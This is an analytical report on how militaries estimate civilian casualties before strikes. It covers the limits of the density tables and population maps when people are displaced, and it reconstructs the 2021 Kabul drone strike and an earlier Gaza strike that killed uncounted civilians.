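The imagery behind an estimate should be no more than 90 days old. The limit rises to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change around the target and the joint force commander, or a formally designated representative, grants a waiver. An analyst with nothing newer than 90 days must present the additional risk to the commander. In 2009, the 180-day limit applied wherever there was no indication of change, with no mention of a commander's decision. The rule suits buildings, but the people in them can change overnight. An 89-day-old picture of a street would satisfy the rule even if a thousand displaced people had arrived since.

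The French armed forces' joint centre for concepts, doctrine and experimentation (CICDE, 2014) presents its estimation method as a tool to support decisions "rather than a restrictive framework". The American instruction likewise treats the estimate as one input among several, and military objectives or the risk to friendly forces may outweigh it. In both countries, a low estimate does not settle whether a strike should go ahead.

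### How reliable is the method?

The method is best supported in its treatment of weapons. The radii come from weapons tests, combat observations and physics-based computer models. Where the data are uncertain, the experts often choose the more cautious value, such as by assuming the least accurate guidance system a warhead can carry. Analysts must pass examinations and requalify after a year without practice. Two trained analysts who start from the same facts should get similar results, and reviewers can question a written estimate. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon calls the process rigorous and says it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes.

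Tests on a range can show how far fragments fly, but not how many people will be in a house in a besieged town. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the CNA study that found nobody calibrating these models against the results of strikes, has pressed the Pentagon to do so. In an email to Defense Daily, he rejected the view that this would be impractical and wrote that it was needed because predicted and actual harm differ. Defense Daily has also reported the argument that better calibration could help commanders, by allowing strikes that the model now needlessly discourages if it overstates casualties in some cases, and by removing a systematic error if it understates them.

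Even a willing department would find it difficult to compare estimates with outcomes. There is no casualty estimate for a strike whose assessment ended at "CDE 4 Low", and a strike that a commander called off has no outcome. If a strike with an estimate of 18 casualties causes 40, the population density figure may have been wrong, but the cause may also be something the method deliberately excludes, such as a passing bus or the rockets exploding. Investigators would have to record the cause and obtain a reliable casualty count, which the US files from Iraq and Syria seldom contain.

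These doubts extended to the NCV, because a threshold is of little use if the estimate compared with it is unreliable. Defense Daily reported that the lack of checks had reduced confidence in the NCV, and the Pentagon removed it from its targeting doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, told Defense Daily that the loss mattered because an NCV forced commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties were acceptable before they entered a theatre of war. The NCV was never an absolute limit, however. Defense Daily also reported that Lloyd Austin, who became defense secretary in 2021, had given flexibility to field commanders who wanted to strike but were limited by an NCV.

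### The civilian-harm reforms and their reversal

Past strikes created pressure for change. According to Army Times' *US revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (2023), the Pentagon launched two reviews in 2021, one of a 2019 strike in Baghouz, Syria, that killed dozens of people and the other of the battle for Raqqa. On 27 January 2022, Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm, in a memorandum that the Department of War (then the Department of Defense) cites in its annual report on casualties in 2021.

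The 36-page plan appeared that August. The Intercept's *Two Decades Into Forever Wars, the Pentagon Finally Unveils Plan to Reduce* (2022) reports that experts praised it cautiously but stressed that everything depended on how the Pentagon carried it out. One of its aims was to give commanders better knowledge of the civilians around a target, which is the weakest input to the level 5 formula. In December 2023 the department followed the plan with a 52-page instruction. According to Army Times, the instruction applies the plan from the top of the Pentagon down to the services and regional commands, and covers both preventing harm and responding when civilians die.

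The two documents could give people in the commands the job of asking who was living near a target and learning from earlier strikes, though they could not make a density table accurate. That work depended on keeping the staff. In March 2025, US news organisations reported that the department, now under Pete Hegseth, planned to close the office in charge of the plan and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supported it with training and expertise. Closing them would leave the formula and the tables in place, since both are older than the reforms, but would remove people who worked to improve the information that goes into them.

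The annual casualty report has a separate legal basis, Section 1057 of a defence act, and it continued. But assessors still made the counts in its 2026 edition from a distance, so the counts are a poor basis for correcting pre-strike estimates.

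## Validation studies: how accurate population maps are in war and displacement

Hardly anyone can go house to house during a war to check the population densities used in the American casualty formula. Researchers have had more success testing gridded population datasets, which are maps that estimate the number of people in each small square of land. They can compare a map's figures for whole neighbourhoods with counts from a census or a camp administration, where these exist. Aid agencies use these maps to plan vaccinations and flood relief.

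LandScan, one of the best-known population maps, comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which also produces the US density tables. *LandScan Global 30 Arcsecond Annual Global Gridded Population Datasets* (Lebakula, Sims and colleagues, 2025) includes national security and counterterrorism among the map's uses. The casualty formula does not use the map. But where Oak Ridge builds its population figures from individual buildings, it takes occupancy from the density tables, so a weakness in the tables can carry over to the map.

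### From a census total to a grid

A census usually publishes totals for districts and not for streets. Take an invented district with 20,000 residents that covers three squares of the map. The mapmakers give each square a weight, which expresses how many people they expect there relative to the other squares. Many buildings, a main road or bright lights at night raise the weight, and water or a steep slope lowers it. Then they share out the census total:

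People in a square = district total × weight of the square ÷ sum of all weights

With weights of 5, 3 and 2, the squares receive 10,000, 6,000 and 4,000 people. These counts always add up to the census total, so a wrong weight puts people in the wrong square without changing the district's total.

The datasets differ mainly in how their makers choose the weights. WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton, uses a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Thomson, Leasure and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?* The program learns how population density in whole census units relates to factors such as night lights and distance to roads, then applies that relationship to 100-metre squares. The mapmakers rescale the results to match the census.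 GHS-POP, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, distributes people in proportion to building volume.

For most countries, LandScan's developers start from the previous year's map. They count the buildings in each square and multiply by a fixed number of people per building for that country. They raise the square's weight, in proportion, only if the result is higher than last year's population. Analysts then compare the map with satellite images and correct it by hand. In one early version, the model placed people around a rock in an African desert that software had labelled as a building.

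Software also misses buildings. Lebakula and colleagues cite a recall of roughly 70 percent for both Microsoft's and Google's building maps, so about three in ten buildings are missing. The census total still includes the people who live in them, and the formula assigns those people to places where the software detected buildings.

Mapmakers can also estimate population without a census total, with a "bottom-up" method. Survey teams count everyone in a sample of small areas, and a model applies the relationship between people and buildings there to estimate the population of the rest of the country. *Census-independent population mapping in northern Nigeria* used this method because the census figures there were old and unreliable. GRID3, an international programme that helps governments map their populations, mostly in Africa, publishes country maps of this kind. The method avoids the errors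 of an old census, but it needs survey teams, which can rarely work where there is fighting.

| Dataset | Main inputs | People it places | Size of square | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LandScan Global | Census totals, buildings, last year's map, hand edits | Average over 24 hours | About 1 km | Yearly |
| WorldPop (global series) | Census totals, roads, waterways, night lights | Residents | About 100 m | Yearly figures |
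| GHS-POP | Census totals, volume of buildings | Residents | 100 m | Five-year steps, with projections to 2030 |
| GRID3 | Sample counts or a recent census, buildings | Residents | About 100 m | Country by country, at no fixed interval |

WorldPop and GHS-POP map people where they live, which is roughly where they are at night. LandScan gives a 24-hour average because it is meant to estimate how many people a sudden disaster would catch at an unknown hour. For a workshop where 40 people work for eight hours a day, that average is about 13. *LandScan HD*, a finer version with squares of about 90 metres, averages daytime and night-time figures, which would give 20. Neither number helps a planner choose between a day and a night attack, because the workshop has 40 people in it during the shift and none the rest of the time.

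### When 4,000 people move

Suppose the district has 4,000 buildings with five residents each. Shelling drives 4,000 people out of 800 buildings in the most crowded square, and they move into 200 buildings in the least crowded one, where 1,000 people already live. Those 200 buildings now hold 5,000 people, or 25 each. The map still shows five people in each of them, and it still places the 4,000 displaced people in the buildings they left.

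| Area | People present | People on the map | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 buildings | 5,000 | 1,000 | −80% |
| The square around them | 8,000 | 4,000 | −50% |
| The whole district | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0% |

A population map could have the correct total for a district of 200 buildings but show 20 people in four buildings that actually hold 100. A strike on those four buildings would endanger 100 people, yet the map would exactly match a fresh count of the whole district. Most accuracy tests are of this kind. As Thomson and colleagues explain, mapmakers generally calculate accuracy for the same areas as the census figures they started from, because they have no finer counts.

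No new buildings have gone up in this example, so LandScan's automatic step would leave every weight unchanged. The analysts could still correct the map by hand. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they adjusted figures for displaced people using media reports, recent satellite images and records of damage. They also cut the population of Aghdam, a ruined and deserted city in Azerbaijan, to almost zero. But they can make such edits only if somebody knows that people have moved, and the map comes out once a year.

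Destruction causes the opposite error. WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* acknowledges that current datasets typically track growth in buildings but capture dismantled or destroyed settlements poorly. In Gaza, a map based on such data could still place residents in neighbourhoods that bombing has flattened.

### Comparisons with finer counts

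Where a census publishes figures for small areas, researchers can add up the map's estimates for the squares inside each area and compare the total with the census. *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025) did this for GHS-POP in 69 metropolitan zones and found an average difference of about 50 percent per census tract. Mexico wasn't at war and has a working statistical office, so the result is evidence about the method itself.

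Population maps can be compared with each other without a census. *Using satellite imagery to understand and promote sustainable development* (2020) reports an average correlation of 0.45 between three datasets across 47 African countries, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Part of the disagreement arises because LandScan estimates a 24-hour average population, and part may come from the shortage of census data for training the models. In studies from China and Europe, accuracy tended to fall as the areas became smaller.

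LandScan is especially hard to test, since no census records the average number of people in a place over a day. Lebakula and colleagues compared it with the 2021 residential figures for American census tracts and found a mean gap of about 1,626 people per tract. They take the gap as a sign that the model moves people from their homes to their workplaces, as it should, but error would also produce a gap, and the comparison cannot separate the two causes. They call gridded datasets in general "difficult to validate and impossible to verify" at the level of single squares.

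Because fine-scale population counts were lacking, Thomson and colleagues simulated a population. They marked the buildings on satellite images of Khomas, the region around Windhoek in Namibia, and assigned realistic households to them, so they knew where every simulated person lived. They then introduced errors by removing households whose buildings did not yet exist 5, 10 or 15 years earlier, and by leaving out up to 60 percent of slum households and 10 percent of the others, as a poor census might. Combining these errors with two ways of grouping the results into larger areas gave 32 versions of the census, and they made a WorldPop-style map from each.

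The errors in single squares were large, especially in slums. The main cause was that density was averaged over large areas before the program learned from it. If a slum and a spacious suburb are in the same district, the program is trained only on the district's average density and never learns that a square can be as crowded as the slum. The same would happen with a street full of displaced families. The simulation covers one method in one region, and WorldPop has since published maps that place people only in squares with buildings.

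An old or inaccurate census made the maps' errors worse. Windhoek's slums grew so fast that even a faultless 2001 census would contain only 38 percent of the slum households of 2016. To choose realistic error rates, the team collected published estimates of the share of people missed by censuses in poorer countries. These averaged 46 percent in slums, 6 percent in other urban areas and 7 percent in the countryside.

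Researchers planned a mortality survey in Iraq with the 2008 edition of LandScan. *A two-stage cluster sampling method using gridded population data* notes that the country had not held a census for decades, so every available dataset depended on outdated counts. Coalition aircraft began bombing Islamic State there in 2014.

Oak Ridge has recently tried to show how uncertain its figures are. Adams, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) point out in *LandScan mosaic enables high-resolution gridded population estimates with explicit uncertainty* that LandScan HD treats a building of unknown use as a home and a building of unknown height as having one or two floors. Their new model estimates use and height from the building's shape and surroundings. It also draws occupancy from the whole range in the density tables, whereas LandScan HD uses only the middle value. After ten thousand runs, it produces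 a range for each square instead of a single figure.

The team could test part of its model. In the Philippines, the new estimates of building height were off by 0.63 floors on average, compared with about 1.15 for the old assumption. The team couldn't test the number of people, because counts for individual buildings rarely exist, so it compared the population map with satellite images by eye. For the part of Iloilo City most at risk of flooding, the new model gives about 317,000 people, LandScan HD 269,000 and WorldPop 186,000. Some of the difference arises because one figure is for residents and the others are daily averages. The model's range may not help in a war either, because it reflects the occupancy data in the tables, and a house with 25 people in it may fall far outside that data.

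### The dam records and the dispute over them

Dam resettlement provides an unusual check on population maps that doesn't depend on a census. Before a reservoir fills, the authorities move the people who live in the valley and usually count them on the ground. Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, studied 307 such projects in 35 countries. They added up the people inside each reservoir's outline on five population maps dated five to nine years before the dam's completion. Because the outlines were on average too small, they multiplied the result by 1.23.

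All five maps undercounted the population. For every 100 people the authorities resettled, WorldPop had placed 47 in the valley, LandScan 32 and GHS-POP 16. WorldPop's shortfall fell from about 80 percent for 2000 to 32 percent for 2010, the last year the study covers. Láng-Ritter and colleagues suspected that censuses miss many rural people, and some newspapers concluded that the world might have billions more people than previously thought.

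Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) objected in *Billions uncounted?* that residents often leave long before a dam is complete. One German reservoir took almost 30 years to build, and the authorities bought up the settlements soon after the project began, so a map from the decade before completion would correctly show few people. The researchers also note that 203 of the 307 sites are in China. Without these, one map's shortfall falls from 67 to 12 percent, while WorldPop's rises from 53 to 71 percent.

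In a reply summarised by WorldPop, the mapmakers say their models assume that lakes and rivers stay where they are, and so cannot account for the flooding of a valley. They say the people are still on the map, in nearby squares, and that the differences between the datasets largely disappear when the comparison includes another five kilometres around each reservoir. The mapmakers have an interest in this result, but Aalto University's *Significant proportion of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study* now carries a note in which the dam researchers accept part of the point, writing that people whom the maps put in the wrong place may still have been counted.

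The critics have the better argument about the size of the world's population, but who is right hardly matters for an attack on a village. The collateral hazard area covers only the target's surroundings, and the map can miss a family living there either because it places them three kilometres away or because no census counted them.

### Counting tents and shelters

Displaced people who build their own shelters are easier to find from above. *Validity and feasibility of a satellite imagery-based method for rapid estimation* tested the simplest approach at eleven camps and urban neighbourhoods in Africa, Asia and Haiti. Analysts counted the structures on a satellite image, multiplied that number by the people per structure given in earlier reports, and compared the result with the best available population count.

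At four sites, including Kakuma in Kenya and Kutupalong in Bangladesh, the estimate came within 10 percent. At three it was off by 10 to 30 percent. It was far too low for two sites in Haiti and for Sherkole in Ethiopia, where the only occupancy figure was implausible. Some of the accurate estimates were partly luck. In Bairro Esturro, in Mozambique, the analysts found too few homes and assumed too many people in each, and the two errors cancelled out. Errors like these can produce an accurate total for a neighbourhood even when the figures for nearly every house are wrong.

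Software speeds up the counting. *PulseSatellite* (2020), a tool for humanitarian analysts, mapped 77.3 percent of the structures in camps that were not in its training data. This rose to 94.7 percent after a person corrected part of the image and retrained the program on it. *TEMPO* (2025), which tracks changes in buildings worldwide, detected the growth of the Métché camp in eastern Chad, where tens of thousands of people took refuge from the war in Sudan.

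The occupancy figure remains the weak point. *A high resolution spatial population database of Somalia for disease risk mapping* reports calculated densities of 18,302 people per square kilometre in towns and 77,199 in the displacement camps of the Afgooye corridor, near Mogadishu. An analyst who mistakes a camp for an ordinary part of town will estimate less than a quarter of its true population. Displaced people who move into existing houses, schools or workshops add no new roofs to count, so this method would find none of the 4,000 newcomers in the 200 buildings.

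### Following people by phone, Facebook and car

Phones move with their owners, which makes them attractive to anyone who needs recent population figures, reportedly including the Israeli army in Gaza. Only some phones report their position, so analysts scale up the count. Suppose a town had 10,000 residents before the war and 500 phones there were sending locations. Each phone stands for 20 people, so if 250 phones are still sending locations a month later, the estimate is 5,000. But the calculation also gives 5,000 if everyone has stayed and half the phones are silent because a mast has lost power. The analyst needs another source to tell the two cases apart.

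*Producing population-level estimates of internal displacement in Ukraine* (2025) used pre-war population figures to scale up GPS data from phones. The national totals agreed with those of the International Organization for Migration (IOM), which interviewed 2,000 people a month by telephone, and with estimates from social media. This is good evidence that the totals are about right for people with phones, but weaker evidence for everyone else, because all three sources miss people who have no phone or no signal. The comparison could not validate estimates for a single town, because the IOM's sample, if spread evenly over Ukraine's 24 regions and Kyiv, comes to about 80 interviews each. The phone data also did not show who the displaced people were.

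*The potential of Facebook advertising data for understanding flows of people* (2022) used the audience sizes that Facebook quotes to advertisers to estimate where people leaving Ukraine had gone. By the fifth week of the war, the number of Ukrainian-speaking users had risen in every EU country, and Poland accounted for 33 percent of the increase, Germany for 17 and Czechia for 15. In Poland and Hungary, the trend resembled the UN refugee agency's arrival figures. The data exclude everyone under 18, and children made up much of the group because the Ukrainian government had barred most men between 18 and 60 from leaving. The researchers argue that the adults, mostly women with phones, were probably better represented than usual. Phone data also miss small children, unless an analyst adds them by assuming a family size.

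Software can count cars in satellite images even where people don't carry phones. *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring* (2026) trained software on more than 100,000 marked vehicles in 54 Middle Eastern cities, then compared changes in the counts with reported displacement during the Syrian war, including the battle of Al-Bab in 2016 and 2017. The researchers warn that the method suits Ukraine better than places where few people own a car, and that cloud and irregular images left gaps in the record.

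Some of these newer methods still depend on the older maps. *Assessing internal displacement patterns in Ukraine* took the population of each region from WorldPop, and *Estimation of internal displacement in Ukraine from satellite-based car detections* used WorldPop's 2020 figures to decide which cities to watch. Outside those cities, the car study covered only selected places such as border crossings, so it would have missed a village that took in several hundred people from Kharkiv.

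## Case investigation: the Kabul drone strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021 the US military fired a missile into a family's courtyard in Khwaja Burgha, a working-class district of Kabul, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Even an accurate population map could only have shown planners that the district was full of homes. The Intercept (2021) reported the family's account the next day. Drones had filmed the strike, and investigators later questioned the people responsible under oath, so outsiders know more about how this family went uncounted than they usually learn about a strike. A single case can show how several such errors combine, though not how often they happen.

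### Eight hours behind a white Toyota

In August 2021, the United States was evacuating people through Kabul airport at the end of its war in Afghanistan. On 26 August, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans at one of the airport's gates. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the region, later said at a briefing that commanders received more than 60 intelligence reports about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Some of the reports supported each other and some conflicted, but a white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly.

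The strongest lead was a compound that ISIS-K planners were thought to be using. As many as six MQ-9 Reapers, which are armed surveillance drones, watched it on the morning of 29 August. A strike cell in Qatar, the team that directed the surveillance and the attack, then followed a car that stopped there. McKenzie gave this chronology:

| Time | What the drones filmed |
|---|---|
| 8:52 am | A white Corolla arrives at the compound, and two men get out and receive a bag |
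| 9:05 am | The car picks up a third man, who is carrying a bag |
| 9:35 am | The three men enter a building that contains the office of a US aid group |
| 11:19 am | They unload bags and jugs from the boot, then leave |
| 12:11 pm | The car stops at an office building for more than an hour |
| 2:00 pm | It returns to the aid office, where men later load the boot |
| 3:47 pm | It leaves with four men inside |
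| 4:11 to 4:39 pm | The driver drops off his three passengers |
| 4:51 pm | He backs into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport |
| 4:53 pm | The missile hits the car |

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old engineer who worked for the aid group Nutrition and Education International. The containers in his boot held water, which he was taking home because the supply there was unreliable, but the strike cell thought they held explosives. The men were unloading jugs at 11:19, and at about that time intelligence arrived that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies somewhere in Kabul. According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, Ahmadi's boss gave him a laptop bag. The bag also seemed suspicious, because the airport bomber had carried his explosives in a computer bag.

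When the car entered the courtyard, it was closer to the airport than it had been all day, and commanders feared it could reach the perimeter within moments. The cell reported two men there, one in the car and one beside it, and took the second for an accomplice. McKenzie said the cell was convinced there were no civilians in the area. To reduce the risk to civilians, the cell fired while the car was parked and set the single Hellfire missile to explode inside it.

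Accounts differ on who approved the strike. McKenzie said the commander of the strike cell had the authority to approve it. But Kaufman and Liebermann, in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, name Major General Chris Donahue, who was in Kabul as commander of the 82nd Airborne Division.

The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC, 2021), which campaigns to protect civilians in war, has published the names of the dead. Ahmadi died with three of his children, Zamir (20), Faisal (16) and Farzad (10), and his cousin Naser (30). The other five were Arwin (7), Benyamin (6), Malika (3), Somaya (3) and Hayat (2).

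Officials cited the fireball, which was much larger than a Hellfire normally produces, as proof that the car had carried explosives. Central Command later concluded that a propane tank behind the car had most likely caught fire, although it could not rule out a small amount of explosive. Civilian experts consulted by the Washington Post and The New York Times had already doubted there was a second large explosion, partly because nearby trees still had leaves and nearby buildings were intact. The cell had mistaken both the water and the fire for signs of a bomb.

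### The inspector general's review

Central Command carried out the first investigation itself, and McKenzie announced on 17 September that the strike had been a mistake. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered a second review, led by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, who was outside the chain of command that had planned the strike.

Said's team worked for 45 days and interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had been directly involved. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a summary of the classified report, the team reconstructed the events independently of earlier reviews, with access to the drone video, the intelligence available to the cell and the cell's chat messages. The review is therefore strong evidence of what the cell believed. The chats support the later testimony that nobody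 there had noticed women or children. The summary does not identify the other seven witnesses, so it is unclear whether Said heard from the family or the aid group.

Said found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with communication failures and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Once the cell suspected the car, it interpreted jugs and bags as equipment for an attack, though Said told reporters that the same intelligence could also have had an innocent explanation.

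He thought the error probably arose when analysts linked the intelligence to that particular house and car, not in the intelligence itself. This leaves open whether the compound was ever the right one. McKenzie maintained that it was linked to ISIS-K and said rockets were fired at the airport from there the next day. Just Security cites later New York Times reporting that the military still did not know where the ISIS-K building was.

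The communication failures involved the teams supporting the strike cell. These teams operated the drones from elsewhere and could add information only through a secure chat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lt. Gen. Said also found that a small group within the cell shared information well among themselves but not widely enough with others.

In the official account, people watched video, read intelligence reports and drew the wrong conclusions. McKenzie said they selected the car because it had stopped at the suspect compound. At the time, the US military had Project Maven, which could search surveillance video for patterns associated with car bombs, and Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* (2026) raises a "very real possibility" that such software nominated the car. The article concedes that it is impossible to know how the car became a target. Said declined to discuss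 methods and sources, so the public record does not rule out an algorithm, but nobody has shown that one was involved.

### Ten dead, two reported

Ten people died and the cell had reported two, so its recall was at most 20 percent, and lower if anyone in the courtyard survived. Its precision was 100 percent if the only test is whether the reported people were there. Checking both reports again would not have revealed the other eight people who died.

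Ahmadi and the man beside the car had been detected but misidentified. Just Security says the second man was Ahmadi's cousin, a former contractor for the US military, and that the cell judged him to be a combatant because of his association with Ahmadi.

Some of the eight missed people were visible in the video. Said's team found evidence of a child in footage from about two minutes before the launch, which must have been around the time Ahmadi backed into the courtyard. Just Security cites a later interview with The New York Times in which Said counted four adults and two children in view with nine seconds to go. The cell had reported only two of those six people.

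Four of the seven children were out of sight at that moment if Said counted the 16-year-old as an adult, and five if he did not. They may have been indoors, behind a wall or inside the car. Central Command also found that "a few partially obscured forms" had moved briefly in the courtyard, so it was not always clear who was visible and who was hidden.

Stars and Stripes quotes Said as saying that the child at the two-minute mark was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer would have to be deliberately looking. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* reports his weaker claim that the child was not "100 percent obvious". Some of the video is public. Gulf Today's *Pentagon releases first video of botched Kabul airstrike* (2022) describes about 25 minutes of footage, released after The New York Times sued, in which the people are indistinct. The Dallas Express reports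 that a blurry figure in white appears next to a taller one in black as the car backs in.

Said's judgement and the public's are not fair tests of what a watcher could have noticed, because Said and the public already knew that children had died there, and Said's team had weeks to study the video. A better test would show the video to trained watchers who did not know the outcome, mixed in with videos of courtyards without children. The Department of Defense's summary mentions no such test. Even if the child was hard to spot, that does not explain why the cell was so sure that the courtyard was clear. Just Security asks why, after two decades of strikes that had killed children, nobody in the cell was specifically trained to look for them.

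### A warning that came too late

The CIA, which was outside the cell, seems to have noticed the children. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand, in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, cite three sources who said that the agency sent an urgent warning just after the launch that civilians were probably in the area and that there might be children in the car. The missile hit seconds later. The CIA declined to comment, and Lillis and colleagues could not establish whether the military had told the agency that it was about to fire.

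According to Just Security's summary of the press reports, the CIA had indications before the strike that children were present, but these did not reach the operators in time because the analysts worked elsewhere. Said appeared to confirm this, though he was vague because the details were classified. The difference in timing matters because if the analysts saw children before the launch, a direct line to the cell might have saved ten lives. If they saw them only afterwards, a better connection would have helped only if the crew could still have steered the missile away.

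In January 2023, The New York Times used another lawsuit to obtain 66 redacted pages from Central Command's investigation. According to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023), the pages show that the military knew of civilian casualties by 2 am the morning after the strike. Central Command had publicly acknowledged possible civilian casualties within about six hours of the strike. Yet on 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon did not confirm until 17 September that the strike had killed only civilians.

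By then reporters had reconstructed Ahmadi's day, partly from security camera footage from the places he visited. McKenzie said his investigators had made some use of The New York Times's work.

### Would more cameras, another watcher or more time have helped?

More drones probably would not have helped much. As many as six flew over the suspect compound that morning, at least two filmed the strike, and the child at the two-minute mark was already on video. Another angle might have revealed someone behind a wall, but a drone could not have seen people inside the house. More video could also have strengthened the mistaken belief about Ahmadi, since the cell misinterpreted nearly every stop he made. Security cameras on the ground were more useful to the reporters, but American forces stayed at the airport and had nobody nearby who could look.

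A second watcher had the best chance of noticing the children in the video. Said's team found them there, and the CIA's analysts apparently saw them in real time. But the watcher would have had to work independently. One told to watch the bomber's car would probably have missed the children too, because people following one object often overlook others in plain view. The watcher would also have needed a way to stop the attack. Typing a message in a chat is slow, and the person approving the strike may not be reading it. A watcher who recognised the children only nine seconds before the launch would have had almost no time to send a message.

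Another analyst, assigned to find innocent explanations, might also have questioned the identification of Ahmadi. The cell followed him to the aid group's office twice without learning what the building was. Either the office was missing from the no-strike list or nobody connected its entry to the car's movements. In either case, that analyst would have had a reason to look up the address.

A longer wait could have helped with all three errors, but the time needed would have differed greatly between them. McKenzie said this was "not a rushed strike", because the cell had watched the car for eight hours, but he also said his forces had no time to develop a pattern of life. Both statements are true if the second refers to the house, since his chronology includes only two minutes of the car in the courtyard and no earlier surveillance of the house.

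Two minutes of video are weak evidence that there are no civilians at a family home late in the afternoon. If there was a 0.9 chance that civilians were in or around the house, and a 0.3 chance that two minutes of watching would reveal one, there would still be an 86 percent chance that they were present after the watchers saw no civilians. Both inputs are guesses, but a low value for the first is hard to justify for a house on a residential street.

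A few more minutes would probably have revealed more people. Said described one child at the two-minute mark and two shortly before the launch, so the number in view may have been growing. Discovering who Ahmadi was could have taken days. Analysts typically spend days or longer building up a pattern of life before a counterterrorism strike, according to Roll Call. Here they would have seen a man who drove to work at an aid group and came home to his family.

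Waiting was risky, however. If the car had held a bomb, the driver could have set off for the airport at any moment, and a moving car in a crowded city is harder to hit without harming bystanders. The commanders did not know he was bringing water home. Even so, the car was parked, its passengers had left and drones were overhead, so waiting a few minutes would have been less dangerous than waiting days. The airport's gates were also closed, according to McKenzie, which lowered the risk to the crowds who would otherwise have been there.

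McKenzie acknowledged that, because resources were limited, his forces tracked no one else as closely as Ahmadi that day. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that they never tracked the Corolla that the intelligence was about. If that car existed, the cell missed it while watching the wrong car.

### Recommendations and objections

Said recommended that strike cells adopt procedures to counter confirmation bias, such as a "red team" that argues against the prevailing interpretation, and share information more widely, including with supporting teams elsewhere. He also recommended that the military review how it checks for civilians before a strike. The first recommendation might have prevented the misidentification of Ahmadi, and the other two address the children in the video and the late warning. None would have accounted for a child indoors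 unless the review also led cells to assume a house was occupied until they had evidence that it was empty.

The recommendations covered only urgent, defensive strikes in urban areas. Said described the attack as very unusual and warned against drawing conclusions from it about other drone strikes, for which analysts normally have days. McKenzie also rejected comparisons with the strikes the US planned to carry out in Afghanistan after its withdrawal, saying these would probably have to meet a higher standard.

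Steven Kwon, president of Nutrition and Education International, called the investigation "deeply disappointing and inadequate". In a statement published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented the aid group, he asked how the military could follow Ahmadi for eight hours without finding out who he was or why he was at a US aid organisation's office. Hina Shamsi of the ACLU said that the errors were "all too common" in US strikes and that the recommendations would not prevent more of them. She also criticised the military for leaving false allegations about Ahmadi and his colleagues uncorrected for 19 days, which she said endangered his relatives and co-workers, and called for their urgent evacuation.

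CIVIC argued that investigators had found the same problems in US strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Somalia. It asked the Pentagon to publish Said's report, as it had published reports on earlier strikes in Kunduz and Mosul. CIVIC also wanted a department-wide instruction on civilian harm, which the Pentagon issued in 2023.

The critics who say the case was not exceptional have the stronger argument. The bombing three days earlier and the evacuation deadline explain why the cell acted so quickly, and that time pressure may have made it more likely to miss civilians. But the military's own files from Iraq and Syria show that watchers had repeatedly failed to detect civilians before.

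The Pentagon said the people involved had made an honest mistake. Said found their beliefs reasonable given what they knew, and told reporters that the whole process had broken down and that many people were involved. The department said it had withheld the report because it contained highly classified information, and that its first public statements were wrong because the early reviews were quick. Austin apologised, and officials discussed compensation and relocation to the United States with Ahmadi's employer.

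Said left discipline to the chain of command. Austin asked McKenzie and General Richard Clarke, the head of US Special Operations Command, to recommend changes, according to TribLive. According to CBS News' *No troops will be charged in Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, their proposals concerned how to conduct strikes and included no action against anyone involved, and the Pentagon confirmed that it would hold no troops accountable.

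The Pentagon gave Said's full report to operational commanders so that they could make corrections, but the report is classified, so outsiders cannot easily check which corrections they made. The Defense Department's inspector general, a separate office from Said's, set out to examine whether the strike and the reporting afterwards had followed department policy. Its *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) is also classified.

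## Case files: other strikes on people nobody had counted, 2002 to 2017

Lieutenant General Said warned against judging other drone strikes by the one in Kabul, because analysts normally have days to prepare. Governments have given some public account of four earlier strikes that killed people the planners had not counted, and in three of them the planners had far longer than the eight hours available in Kabul. These cases became public because somebody petitioned a court, hostages were among the dead, or the destruction was too large to overlook. They help show how planners miscounted, but they cannot be used to estimate how often that happens.

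### Gaza City, July 2002

On 22 July 2002 an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb on the house where Salah Shehadeh, the head of Hamas's operational branch, was staying. It killed him, his wife, his 15-year-old daughter and another Hamas member. The Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of a later inquiry, *Salah Shehadeh-Special Investigatory Commission*, puts the civilian death toll at 13, with dozens injured. Al Mezan (2011), a human rights group in Gaza, counts eight children among the dead and 150 people injured.

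Israeli officials said soon after the attack that their information had shown no civilians near Shehadeh. But the commission reported in 2011 that the decision-makers had expected some harm to civilians and thought it would be proportionate. They had also called off the operation twice because the daughter was in the house, so they had some means of knowing who was inside.

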